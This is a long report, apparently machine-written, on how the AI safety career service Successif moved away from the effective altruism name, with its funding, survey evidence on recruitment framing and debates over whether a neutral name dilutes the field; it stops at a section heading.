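# Successif and AI safety career support without the effective altruism name

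## What Successif is and how its description of itself changed

Successif is a non-profit organisation that gives free career advice to experienced professionals who want to help reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It usually asks for at least five years of work experience, and its advisers work with people over weeks or months rather than in a single call. It started in 2022 as EA Pathfinder, where "EA" stood for effective altruism, and served people who already shared that movement's values. Today Successif calls its field "AI risk mitigation", and much of what it publishes about itself doesn't mention the movement. Anyone who recruits for this field has to choose whether to mention effective altruism. Leaving it out may attract capable people who have never heard of the movement or who dislike it, but it may also attract people who care less about the purpose of the work.

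Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members work on problems such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics. Many are longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. They tend to worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for the risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not it would end humanity.

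AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In this report, the term covers both technical research on AI systems and AI governance, which deals with the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies and states build and use those systems. People who want to move into either kind of work have long turned to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that grew out of effective altruism and is named after the approximate number of hours in a career.

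### From EA Pathfinder to Successif

The appeal to older professionals began within the effective altruism (EA) movement and used its language. In spring 2022, Ben Snodin's *Mid-career people* urged readers of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to leave their jobs for "EA work". Snodin had spent five years in finance before joining the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and he wrote the post as a message to his earlier self. He defined mid-career as roughly ages 27 to 50 and thought this group had too little advice to draw on. By EA work he mostly meant jobs at organisations with an EA-motivated mission and largely EA-motivated staff. He added in a footnote that an organisation did not have to carry the EA brand to qualify.

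On 29 June 2022 Snodin added a note to the post saying that he and Claire Boine had made a website offering career advice to mid-career people, and that one of them would give the advice. He did not name the site, but it was very probably EA Pathfinder, since the dates fit and Boine later posted Successif's announcements on the forum. The OECD's profile page *Claire Boine* lists her as a senior policy research fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, where she worked on policy for AI and biotechnology.

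Successif published its own account of its founding a year later, on 7 June 2023, and dated its creation to May 2022. The founders believed that some mid-career and senior professionals "aligned with EA values" were not working on the movement's causes because they lacked information, had misconceptions or faced other blockers. They expected a large gain from reaching these people earlier, especially those who could work on longtermist causes. When they looked at the existing advice, they found that 80,000 Hours wrote mostly for young people. The name EA Pathfinder made sense for these professionals, since people who already agreed with effective altruism would know what "EA" meant.

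By the time of this post, Successif had dropped the name. "We have rebranded", it wrote, without giving a date or a reason. It now said its mission was to help "professionals motivated by evidence and reason" into jobs where they could do a great deal of good. That phrase is very close to the usual definition of effective altruism, but only readers who knew the movement would recognise it. In the rest of the post, Successif addressed the movement openly. It introduced itself "to the EA community" and asked members to refer candidates, comment on its strategy and help pay for a new AI programme.

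Its scope was still wide. The post listed six areas:

- technical AI safety and AI governance
- prevention of biological risks
- prevention of nuclear risks
- climate change
- animal welfare
- global health and development

For these it offered workshops, one-to-one mentoring, peer support groups, leadership workshops for women, and job matching. When a reader asked how many people the lessons in the post were based on, Successif said 102 former advisees, 43 of them women. When they applied, 44 had expressed an interest in global health and development, 38 in AI safety, 22 in animal welfare, 17 in biological risks, 11 in climate change and 2 in nuclear risks. People could choose several areas, so the choices add up to 134.

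Successif had singled out longtermist causes, so it is a little surprising that global health came first and that at least 64 of the 102 had not chosen AI safety. But people made these choices when they arrived, before Successif took them through cause prioritisation, an exercise in comparing problems by how much good further work on each could do. Successif did not publish how many changed their minds. In the comments, a representative of High Impact Professionals, a similar service that favours no particular cause, wrote that they understood Successif itself to be already putting most of its resources into AI and longtermist work.

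### The turn to AI

Four months later, on 25 October 2023, Successif formalised this preference. It announced a programme for people who already knew they wanted to work on the catastrophic and existential risks of AI, and it reserved one-to-one advising mainly for them, "with some exceptions". Applicants with other interests kept access to peer support and group coaching, and Successif might refer them elsewhere.

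Successif explained the change by saying that it now expected dangerous AI sooner, which favoured people who could start work without years of study. It added that experienced people could manage staff, bring their networks and mentor younger colleagues in a field short of mentors. Other career services for mid-career people had also multiplied, it said, so those who wanted to work on something else could get help elsewhere. Alongside its advice, Successif offered free self-guided courses in media advocacy, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research.

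The text of the October announcement does not contain "effective altruism" or "EA", so the name dropped out of Successif's announcements within months of the June introduction, well before 2025. Successif still sorted people by motive, however. It had built an internal database of the AI jobs it thought most useful, with the skills each required and the questions interviewers tended to ask, but published only part of it "to avoid helping non-impact oriented individuals secure the same jobs".

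The next description on record, from October 2024, is the EA Forum's *Successif* entry, which the forum's users can edit and which is partly the work of people outside Successif. It kept the phrase "motivated by evidence and reason" but gave the subject as global issues "related to technology, focusing especially on AI Safety", which no longer covered animal welfare or global health.

On 24 July 2025, Successif published *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation*, based on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 people. It calls the field "AI Risk Mitigation" throughout. The text does not mention effective altruism, and it also drops the phrase "evidence and reason" and the word "existential", which the October 2023 announcement had used repeatedly, usually paired with "catastrophic". It keeps some of the movement's vocabulary, though a reader unfamiliar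 with effective altruism could miss it. Successif told readers that their "marginal impact" would be higher in a well-chosen role, and it described advisees who had moved to AI risk work from a "non-impactful organization".

Over the three years, Successif went from describing its audience as people who share EA values, to people moved by evidence and reason, to people with experience who want to reduce AI risk. It is less clear how much this shows about outreach. All of Successif's announcements appeared on the EA Forum, where readers already know the movement and a writer can leave it out for no particular reason. The change of subject also explains part of the change in wording. A service covering both animal welfare and nuclear risk needs a general idea to connect its causes, while a service for AI careers can name AI. But the change of subject cannot explain why Successif dropped the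 name EA Pathfinder, because it did so while it still listed six causes.

A few texts written for other audiences are better evidence. The invitation to *Career Transition Strategies*, an undated online workshop Successif held with a group called SAIGE, gave Successif's mission as "to accelerate career transitions into AI Safety". *Inside Successif*, an event hosted by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, was open to anyone considering a move into AI research, policy or governance. Neither invitation mentions effective altruism. But both hosts work in AI safety, so the people who saw the invitations probably already knew about the subject.

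### Who paid

Successif's best-documented funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with long ties to effective altruism that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. It recommended four grants, which come to about $2.15 million:

| Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two grants, the first in February 2023 | $778,570 | Career advice for experienced professionals |
| A later grant | $1,149,000 over two years | Advice on moving into work on catastrophic risks from AI |
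| June 2025 | $227,000 | RAISEimpact, a management consulting programme for AI safety organisations |

The stated purposes of the grants changed in the same way as Successif's own wording. Open Philanthropy said the first two grants were for a service that helps people "have a higher impact with their careers", without naming a cause. It said the later two-year grant was for helping people into roles "focused on mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". The 2025 money went instead to RAISEimpact, which works with the leaders of AI safety organisations to find what is holding them back in leadership, management and culture, according to Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025). Good Ventures is the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking.

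Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy have almost identical notices for the first $778,570, but Good Ventures lists it under "growing and empowering the EA community", while Open Philanthropy lists it under growing and empowering "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The funder probably renamed its programme, and one notice kept the old label. *Claire Zabel*, a staff biography from Coefficient Giving, supports this reading. It calls the team she ran from 2018 to 2024 Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building and mentions no earlier name. If so, Successif and its funder both moved away from the term "EA", but the notices don't show which did so first or whether either influenced the other.

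### Successif in 2026

Patrick Gruban, a former co-director of effective altruism's German association, now runs Successif. In comments on the EA Forum, he says the board interviewed founders, former colleagues and staff before confirming him in the role. He also mentions RAISEimpact and a programme for women, in addition to the advising.

Successif has also begun to widen its scope again. In late summer 2026 the *Opportunities Board* on effectivealtruism.org, the movement's main website, listed a Successif vacancy for a full-time biosecurity adviser at $90,000, with a deadline of 6 September. The adviser would guide mid-career and senior professionals into work on biological risks, which were one of Successif's six areas in 2023 but do not fall under "AI risk mitigation".

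The vacancy also suggests that Successif has funding, since it is hiring full-time at that salary. In its posts and advertisements, Successif does not give a staff count or budget for 2026, or say that it dropped the name "effective altruism" to reach people unfamiliar with the movement. That motive is plausible, but so are several others.

Successif's public description of itself has changed more than its ties to the effective altruism community. It still publishes on the EA Forum, and Gruban created the forum's entry on it. He also treats Successif as part of that community. When another commenter argued that people and institutions in the community should speak up about conduct that violates its norms, Gruban agreed and announced that Successif would not work with Manifund, a funding platform from the same circles, until he could trust its leadership again.

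On effectivealtruism.org, *Career Advising* describes Successif's service as helping experienced people with "reducing risks from advanced AI". Software generated that summary, so its wording is poor evidence of how Successif describes itself. The listing is more useful as evidence of where Successif finds applicants.

One job advertisement shows most clearly how Successif's wording leaves out its ties to effective altruism. *Application Scorer*, which is undated, offers $30 an hour for two or three hours a week of rating applications to the advising programme. In it, Successif describes its work as helping people into "AI safety and governance" and towards "reducing global catastrophic risks". Successif asks for some knowledge of AI safety and lists familiarity with "high-impact career frameworks" as a bonus, but does not mention effective altruism. The effective altruism movement's own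 job board lists the same job under two causes, AI safety and "Building effective altruism", and includes more engagement with EA among the benefits.

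## Describing the work to people outside effective altruism

Imagine a recruiter writing to the operations director of a large hospital. She has never heard of effective altruism and will decide within a sentence or two whether to read on. The recruiter has three obvious ways to begin:

- Effective altruism first: "Some careers do far more good than others, and with evidence and careful reasoning you can work out which. If you compare problems this way, you may find that your skills would help most somewhere unexpected, such as making advanced AI safe."
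- Existential risk first: "An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody can control, could kill you and everyone you love. Few people work on preventing this, and they need colleagues who can run things."
- AI risk only: "Companies are building AI systems that could do catastrophic damage. The organisations trying to prevent that need people who have managed something as complicated as a hospital."

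All three pitches could lead her to the same job, but they depend on different beliefs. To be persuaded by the effective altruism pitch, she has to accept a general method for comparing ways of doing good, and then accept that AI comes out near the top. The existential risk pitch doesn't require the method, but she has to take several unfamiliar dangers seriously at once. The AI pitch requires only one belief, about a technology she already reads about in the news, but it doesn't help her decide whether AI matters more than the hospital. Successif has moved from the effective altruism pitch to something close to the AI pitch.

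### Zabel's case for leading with the risks

Claire Zabel, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the fullest argument for changing the pitch. She wrote it in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat and published it in 2023 as a personal view. At the time of writing the memo, she led what she called the funder's "Longtermist EA Community Growth" team, a name Open Philanthropy later dropped.

Others had already made parts of the case. The blogger Scott Alexander complained that people in effective altruism opened by asking strangers to care about their descendants in the year 30,000, when they could say that AI might kill everyone now alive. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wanted the pitch to cover only the risk itself. Zabel was more interested in whom the field was failing to recruit.

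Most of Zabel's colleagues had come to the work by wanting to do good impartially, then encountering arguments about the far future, and then concluding that preventing extinction mattered most. She thought newcomers could now skip these steps, because if the risks are large and close, anyone who wants to go on living, or wants their children to, has a reason to reduce them. Ten years earlier, the danger had seemed more remote, and putting it first took unusual moral views. Since then, AI had visibly improved, more credible people had argued for concern, and Covid-19 had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a disaster.

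If people don't need effective altruism or longtermism to do the work, insisting on these ideas needlessly puts off some capable people who find them too utilitarian or too philosophical. Longtermism also suggests far-off problems, which is misleading when the speaker expects trouble soon. Zabel had in mind people who nod along and then do something they find more exciting, not those who reject effective altruism outright. Her only evidence that the field was losing such people was "hints" from her own experience. She also argued that people with no interest in effective altruism would probably be useful here, since they do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare.

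She then asked her readers to imagine waking up without their memories and meeting the arguments about existential risk for the first time. She asked whether they would invent effective altruism and longtermism as the main way to recruit people. She thought they would find this plan overcomplicated, because it takes people through a demanding philosophy to reach a conclusion they could reach without it. She suspected that members overrate this route partly because they took it themselves.

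She also worried about honesty, because it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up in one particular part of it. An organiser of the effective altruism group at Microsoft described the same worry. The organiser gave talks on cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, and people who looked up the movement afterwards might find it preoccupied with extinction and feel duped.

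### The case for keeping effective altruism in the pitch

The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had joined because of the risk argument alone. She added in 2023 that this had been truer a year earlier. She allowed for the fact that the field had recruited through effective altruism for a decade and hardly anyone had tried the risk argument alone, but she still found the share who came through effective altruism surprisingly large.

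She raised other difficulties. Effective altruism's likeable ideas and record of helping the poor can make existential risk seem less strange, although by 2023 she thought this advantage had shrunk or gone. Some people specifically wanted those who handle powerful technology to have broad altruistic sympathies. The goals might also diverge. For example, if the welfare of conscious AI systems turned out to matter more than preventing them from harming humans, someone who had joined only to protect humans would be less helpful.

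She proposed moving a "medium-sized" share of recruiting effort away from effective altruism for a few years while keeping that route strong. She also favoured some recruiting straight into AI safety or biosecurity, but thought a broader label was still useful for teaching background ideas. Her memo therefore gives more support to the existential risk pitch than to a service that talks only about AI.

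One reader asked what would have happened if the movement had settled on one pitch in the early 2010s and stopped explaining its principles. The movement might have taken much longer to discover existential risk. This is a good objection for a movement still choosing its causes, but it has less force for a careers service that has already chosen one.

A commenter on the EA Forum roughly calculated whether fear for oneself can justify a change of career. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, the whole safety field can cut that risk by a tenth, and one person contributes a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person has a one in a million chance of making the difference. With over seven billion people alive, this saves about 7,000 lives on average, but it improves the worker's own odds of survival only about as much as a few minutes of exercise. On these numbers,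 the hospital director would need to care about other people to make the switch, but not about people in the far future.

William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied to Alexander that he doubted anyone could pick the best message by reasoning alone, and he wanted to try several. He was also wary of recruiting people to a means, such as reducing extinction risk, when something else might later serve the end better. He noted that in 2022 many people hated the subject of AI risk, which they saw as a tech-industry obsession or a doomsday cult.

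That last point is now dated. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Zabel had predicted that starting with effective altruism would look increasingly out of place if alarm about AI became widespread.

### What the surveys tested

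In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and charities, published three pilot studies on framing and pointed out that people had argued about the subject almost entirely without data. It funded the studies with money raised on Manifund and a top-up from Open Philanthropy. In all three, participants rated how much they liked something on a seven-point scale.

In a Rethink Priorities survey, about 1,400 US adults rated eight causes, each described in either moderate or more controversial terms. The moderate description of AI risk was about making AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned human extinction. Moderate descriptions generally did better. The wording made a large difference for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but no visible difference for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities put AI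 in neither group. It tested only two descriptions of each cause, so it couldn't tell which words people had reacted to.

In the next study, about 2,100 US adults saw either a set of terms, a set of descriptions, or both together. Most terms did worse alone than with an explanation, largely because more people gave a neutral answer to a name they couldn't interpret. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even without an explanation. "Longtermism" did badly in all three formats, and people picked it as their least favourite more often than any other item.

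The UK study is the most useful for choosing between the three pitches because its roughly 1,200 adults rated both specific causes and general movements, each presented by name with a description. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and action on climate change, which suggests that the public does not strongly dislike the name. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism and 61% would rate it above effective giving. The evidence against "longtermism" is therefore much stronger than the evidence against "effective altruism". Global catastrophic risk reduction did as well as AI safety, so the study provides no evidence that people prefer a narrow cause to a broad one.

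Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets in which people bet on these results before seeing them, and four of the markets were wrong. In three of those four, traders expected "effective altruism" or "effective giving" to beat AI safety, pandemic preparedness or catastrophic risk reduction. The odds were never better than 72%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have expected about two misses. Four misses are still enough to support MacAskill's doubts about armchair reasoning.

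These ratings don't measure whether a professional will change career. Someone can like AI safety without wanting to work on it. A recruiter also doesn't need to appeal to the average adult. A pitch that bores nine people in ten may still be the best one available if the tenth applies. Each participant rated several items, which invites comparison, whereas a prospective recruit would see a single message. Rethink Priorities said that finding out how many people would sign up under each name would require showing each participant just one. It also did not test "AI risk mitigation", the phrase Successif uses. Its researchers have since said they are working on a study that will compare who is recruited by effective altruism framing and by AI framing.

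Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later ran an experiment, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, to find out which messages about AI would make people take a much easier kind of action: signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they gave 1,063 US respondents 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

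Because this method forces a ranking, some message has to come last even if people find all of them persuasive. The result still somewhat weakens the case for Zabel's proposal. She expected "you and your loved ones might die" to feel closer to home than moral philosophy, and it may, but job losses feel closer still. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people already in AI safety are unusually moved by warnings of death, and so misjudge everybody else. In earlier survey work in five countries, they also identified a group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites": highly educated, politically active, mostly in mid-level white-collar jobs, and worried about AI chiefly because of their own work. This group sounds much like the people a mid-career service hopes to reach. But a message about jobs may attract people who want to protect jobs, and the recruiter would still have to explain the catastrophic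 risks to them.

### The reputation of the name

Few people in the United States recognise the name "effective altruism", so it can put off only a few of them. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a name the researchers had made up. After asking people to explain what effective altruism was, the researchers estimated real awareness at 1–2%. About 1% of adults recognised 80,000 Hours.

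Awareness was higher among people who were well paid, well educated or aged 25 to 45, and higher still among those who had attended certain elite universities. Experienced professionals are therefore more likely than most to know the name. Among those who knew it, 65–70% felt positive and 20–28% negative, but these percentages come from roughly 50 to 110 people and are unstable. *Pulse 2024*, the previous round, found that only 51% of those who passed the stricter test of awareness were positive and 38% were negative, yet the researchers found no reliable change between the two rounds.

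People who had never heard of effective altruism read a short description of it, which mentioned charity, global poverty, factory farming and AI. Of these, 57% liked it, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it, so a brief explanation doesn't put most strangers off. It was more popular with Democrats (67% positive) than with Republicans (50%).

The best-known scandal linked to effective altruism is the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was once the movement's public face and was later convicted of fraud. Rethink Priorities found that, among people with some real awareness of effective altruism, those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.5 on average, compared with 5.5 among those who had not. The scandal may explain the gap, but people who know about FTX probably also follow the news more closely and have seen other criticism of the movement.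 Awareness of FTX was already fading by 2025.

All these figures predate the autumn of 2026, when "effective altruism" became a term of abuse in American politics. In mid-September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that leading voices in the Trump administration had turned on the movement that week. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a Pentagon under-secretary called the ideology "dangerous". Two days after Scribner's report, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. According to Nolan and Forlini, opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit wider worry about AI, and that worry seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

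Critics on the left dislike the movement for other reasons. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks its excesses go far beyond the AI doom that Trump complained of. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, thinks it has given Silicon Valley's elite an excuse for hoarding wealth. A recruiter for AI safety might pay most attention to Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Williams wants AI stopped and thinks the movement is too close to the AI companies to stop it. Someone who agrees might answer an advertisement about AI risk but ignore one about effective altruism.

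Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, is more optimistic about the movement. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes him as saying "We're on an up right now". His evidence was attendance at a conference in New York in October. Attendance is a reasonable sign of health among people who already belong, but it is weak evidence of how the movement looks to outsiders, such as a hospital director who has just read the phrase "wacky cult" in the *New York Post*.

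For her, in late 2026, the name probably carries more risk than the 2025 survey suggests. It is less clear how much leaving it out would protect her or the recruiter. eNCA reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has attacked organisations "tied to EA" as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that charge depends more on money and connections than on what an organisation calls itself. Anyone who looks up Successif will find it on effective altruism's websites within minutes. Zabel's worry about honesty applies in reverse, since a recruit who came for AI safety and discovers the connection later may also feel misled. A recruiter can avoid most of this by leaving the name out of the first message and answering plainly when someone asks.

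### Two attempts to reach professionals

Results from real outreach are better evidence than opinion polls, but very few are available. In 2026, a marketer who works with charities met a software engineer at Google who wanted to do more good and was thinking of starting again in psychology. The marketer sent her to effective altruism's websites, where she landed on a page about longtermism and existential risk and couldn't see what it had to do with her. The marketer blamed the movement for presenting its most demanding material first. This is only one anecdote, from someone who designs such introductions for a living. It also counts against Zabel's view as much as for it, because the page combined longtermism, which Zabel wanted to drop, with existential risk, which she wanted to lead with.

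On 22 May 2026, a former Google employee who organises effective altruism events in San Francisco posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, urging people who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety. BlueDot Impact gave a small grant to advertise the post for 12 days. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that it was shown about 118,000 times and led to 2,200 views of the linked guide, 27 bookings for a call within a day, and 13 intake forms. Some people cancelled or didn't turn up. About 11 calls had taken place when the organiser wrote up the results, and five people seemed worth following up, two of them closely.

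Many callers needed an introduction to AI safety, though the organiser had expected people who had read a book or two on the subject and needed advice on what to do next. Several came from "trust and safety", the work of keeping harmful content off online platforms, and assumed that AI safety meant the same thing for chatbots. One, a father, had read about a teenager's suicide and wanted to prevent such harms. The plain name had attracted these callers, as its advocates hope, but they were interested in a different field. Guides and job boards did not help much, because newcomers couldn't tell which parts applied to them.

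By July the post had led to at least five applications to BlueDot, a place on a security residency for one mid-career programme lead, and a late-stage interview for an operations candidate. The organiser did not know how many people had then applied to Successif. No version of the post mentioned effective altruism, so nobody can say whether mentioning it would have led to better or worse results.

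The organiser doubted that a neutral pitch is enough. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* concludes that it is hard to bring someone to the level of conviction employers may want "without a longtermist/EA lens", because weighing a strange future catastrophe against today's harms takes much the same reasoning as effective altruism. This is one effective altruism organiser's view after 11 conversations. The organiser also saw other routes to that conviction, such as being a parent or having read about AI out of curiosity. They thought conviction mattered most in research and policy jobs and least in operations, where the hospital director would probably apply.

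## Deciding whom to accept, and whether a neutral name dilutes the field

Successif can leave effective altruism out of its advertisements and still be selective about whom it advises. The usual worry about a neutral name is that it will dilute the field, which would gain people while its average commitment, judgment or clarity of purpose falls. An applicant can lack one of these qualities without lacking the others.

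A machine-learning engineer lacks commitment if he can recite the arguments about catastrophe but is also applying for jobs that would make AI more powerful, and will accept whichever offer comes first. William MacAskill estimated in 2025 that a technical safety job at some employers could start at about $1 million a year, including equity, so wanting one is no longer much evidence of a person's motives.

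A policy officer has worried about extinction for years. She adopted the first plan she read, which was to control exports of AI chips, and can't say what evidence would make her give it up. She is clearly committed, but she has stopped asking whether the plan helps.

A bank's head of compliance might have spent five years on "AI risk", meaning privacy law, biased lending decisions and the bank's liability for a chatbot's bad advice. He may be dedicated and shrewd, but he works in a different field from Successif's.

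A neutral name is most clearly at fault in the compliance officer's case, just as the plain words "AI safety" attracted content moderators to the LinkedIn post. Recruiters can't assume that AI researchers have catastrophe in mind either. When a recent survey asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. It isn't what the others think of first, though many of them may share that worry, since the question asked for only one.

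In May 2025 a writer who posts on the EA Forum as Mjreard complained that an introductory reading in BlueDot Impact's course covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before it reached the "real risks". More than once, Mjreard had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. These are one person's recollections, and BlueDot may have changed the reading since. Still, dilution caused by a vague statement of purpose is the easiest kind to prevent. If the advertisement uses the word "catastrophic" and gives an example, most compliance officers will see that the job isn't for them.

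### Koehler's case for keeping effective altruism

Better wording won't improve the policy officer's judgment. Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, was more concerned with this problem. In September 2025 she published a memo she had written for a meeting of people who help run the effective altruism (EA) movement. 80,000 Hours had already made AI its focus, but Koehler wanted her team to keep teaching EA ideas and sending readers to the EA community because she thought this would help the AI work. This was her personal view, though it was shaping her team's strategy.

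Koehler began from the fact that nobody has a settled plan for making advanced AI go well. She compared the effort to a startup still testing its products, rather than a factory that only needs more staff. People who join have to keep asking whether their work helps, and change course when it doesn't. She acknowledged that plans were taking shape in some areas, such as the governance of AI chips. But other concerns, such as people using AI to seize power, had surfaced only recently, and researchers were still working out what the problem was.

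She also expected AI to raise moral questions that common sense can't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to build the most advanced ones first. The field is full of hype, money and politics, which pull people towards whatever is fashionable or profitable. A community that talks openly about right and wrong can help its members resist that pull by rewarding those who do the right thing.

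Koehler considered the reply that people can behave well without moral theory. She thought this was easier in familiar situations, where long experience has shaped our habits. In a world that AI has transformed, people would have to ask explicitly what is right and act on the answer.

She thought effective altruism was fairly good at preparing people for this. Its goal of doing the most good is so abstract that its methods and causes stay open to revision. It also teaches useful concepts, such as scope sensitivity (giving more weight to a problem when it affects more people) and moral patienthood (whose interests count). In her view, the professional AI safety community preferred concrete work to frequent rethinking, and its wish to seem normal made explicit moral argument awkward. Its focus on threats to humans also made it uneasy about the question of whether AI systems might have claims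 of their own. She admitted that she didn't know the alternatives deeply, and that effective altruism had produced Sam Bankman-Fried. She thought a new movement designed for the purpose might do better, but expected that any attempt to build one would be slow and would probably fail.

Koehler's argument is convincing for people who will choose research directions or write policy. It is weaker for the hospital director, who would need to understand why her new employer exists but would rarely have to decide whether an AI system has rights. It also doesn't follow that every recruiter has to use the name. Koehler thought it would be reasonable to build the same habits of mind into the AI safety community instead.

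Koehler attached several anonymous comments to the memo. One commenter thought that teaching EA concepts achieves little unless the learner already leans that way, and that EA material works mostly by attracting such people and bringing them into a network. Another person disagreed and thought that the material often develops people's thinking. The question matters a good deal for Successif. If the material mainly attracts the right people, a service with a neutral name has lost a filter, which it can replace with questions on its application form. If the ideas themselves improve judgment, the service has to teach them after people arrive. Successif did some of this teaching in 2023, when its AI programme included a workshop called "Pathways to catastrophic and existential risks".

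### Did the strongest people come through effective altruism?

Several of Koehler's readers cited the movement's record in its favor. One wrote that many of the most exciting people in AI safety had come through EA, and that this was still true long after others had a chance to prove it wrong. Someone who worked on grants for both fields at Open Philanthropy thought EAs were still "person-for-person outperforming", for instance in founding research agendas.

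In a memo for the same meeting, MacAskill quoted a list of 13 influential people that included Neel Nanda, the evaluator Beth Barnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky. To be listed, a person had to have posted or commented on the EA Forum and seemed at least "EA-adjacent" to the compiler. This test is loose because the forum has long been one of the main places to discuss AI risk, so posting there shows little about how someone got started. Yudkowsky, for example, was writing about the dangers of AI before effective altruism had a name.

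The pattern may also reflect where recruiters looked. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% cited a specific field-building project (one that recruits and trains people for the field) as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. For years, the people doing this work in AI safety operated largely through effective altruism. If they had this much influence on who entered, many of today's leading figures would have an EA background even if equally able people had been available elsewhere.

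When organisers did recruit outside effective altruism, able people turned up quickly. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), a student-group organiser who posts as kuhanj reported that AI safety programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes, with similar outreach. The AI safety activities attracted about two dozen top performers in international competitions and students with serious research experience, but very few such students took part in the effective altruism ones.

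Applying to a student programme is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career, and kuhanj said the groups were too new to show whether members would stay committed. The groups had also put less emphasis on truth-seeking, which is the policy officer's weakness. Commenters described people from AI safety groups who were applying for, or had already taken, jobs advancing AI capabilities. That looks like the engineer's weakness, but nobody in the discussion gave comparable figures for people recruited through effective altruism.

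A fair test would follow people who entered by each route in the same year and have someone who didn't know their route judge their work. Until somebody does this, it remains plausible that recruits from effective altruism are better on average, but the MIT figures make it hard to believe that only they are talented.

Membership in the movement is also an unreliable sign of commitment to AI safety. In a 2024 survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an effective altruist cause, about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. Rethink Priorities objected that in its larger surveys, the most engaged members gave AI and biological risks the highest priority. The surveys used different questions and samples, but they all found many members who put other causes first. Conversely, kuhanj had the impression that impartial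 concern for others was not the main motive for a large share, perhaps most, of those working full-time on existential risk from AI.

### The argument for two separate fields

Well before Koehler wrote, some people in effective altruism wanted AI safety to become more independent of the movement. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), Tom Barnes very tentatively suggested that AI safety should grow among AI researchers while effective altruism grew in other causes. The movement would then relate to AI safety roughly as it does to global health, a field that exists independently of it.

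One commenter on Barnes's post thought AI safety had already lost recruits because of the overlap. The commenter had met someone at a 2023 effective altruism conference in London who hadn't known such events covered AI safety until somebody suggested going. Another commenter feared that effective altruists who couldn't find jobs would move to AI because the funding was there, "out of necessity instead of conviction". If so, the EA name doesn't keep out people with weak commitment, because some of them are already effective altruists.

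By 2025 AI safety had largely separated from effective altruism. MacAskill described it as a field with its own momentum and institutions, whose student groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on campus. He wanted the movement to continue its existing work while expanding into neglected related questions, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power among a few people. He thought these questions particularly needed people with the movement's habits of mind, but noted that few organisations existed to employ them. This suggests a rough division of labour in which a careers service can recruit for established AI safety jobs without the effective altruism name, while effective altruism finds people for work that hardly anyone yet funds.

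Mjreard was more worried that an organisation would play down its real aims to attract better staff and connections, intending to use its influence later, and gradually forget what the influence was for. A reader of the post said this could happen if new hires shift the culture slightly, the staff most concerned about extinction dislike the change and leave, and the next round of hiring shifts it further.

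Mjreard gave the example of a retreat held by an effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of about 25 guests were vegetarian or vegan, where Mjreard would once have expected about 70%, and a talk on earning money in order to give it away got mostly polite nods. Mjreard said the scene was fictionalised, so the numbers aren't data, and diet is an odd measure of how seriously someone takes AI. The account of how organisations drift is more persuasive than the example. Drift also matters more for Successif than for a student group, because experienced professionals are more likely to become the managers who hire people and set strategy.

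Even so, Mjreard didn't think everyone in AI safety had to advertise their roots in effective altruism. Mjreard objected to people who had gone further and begun to disparage the movement.

### How Successif chooses

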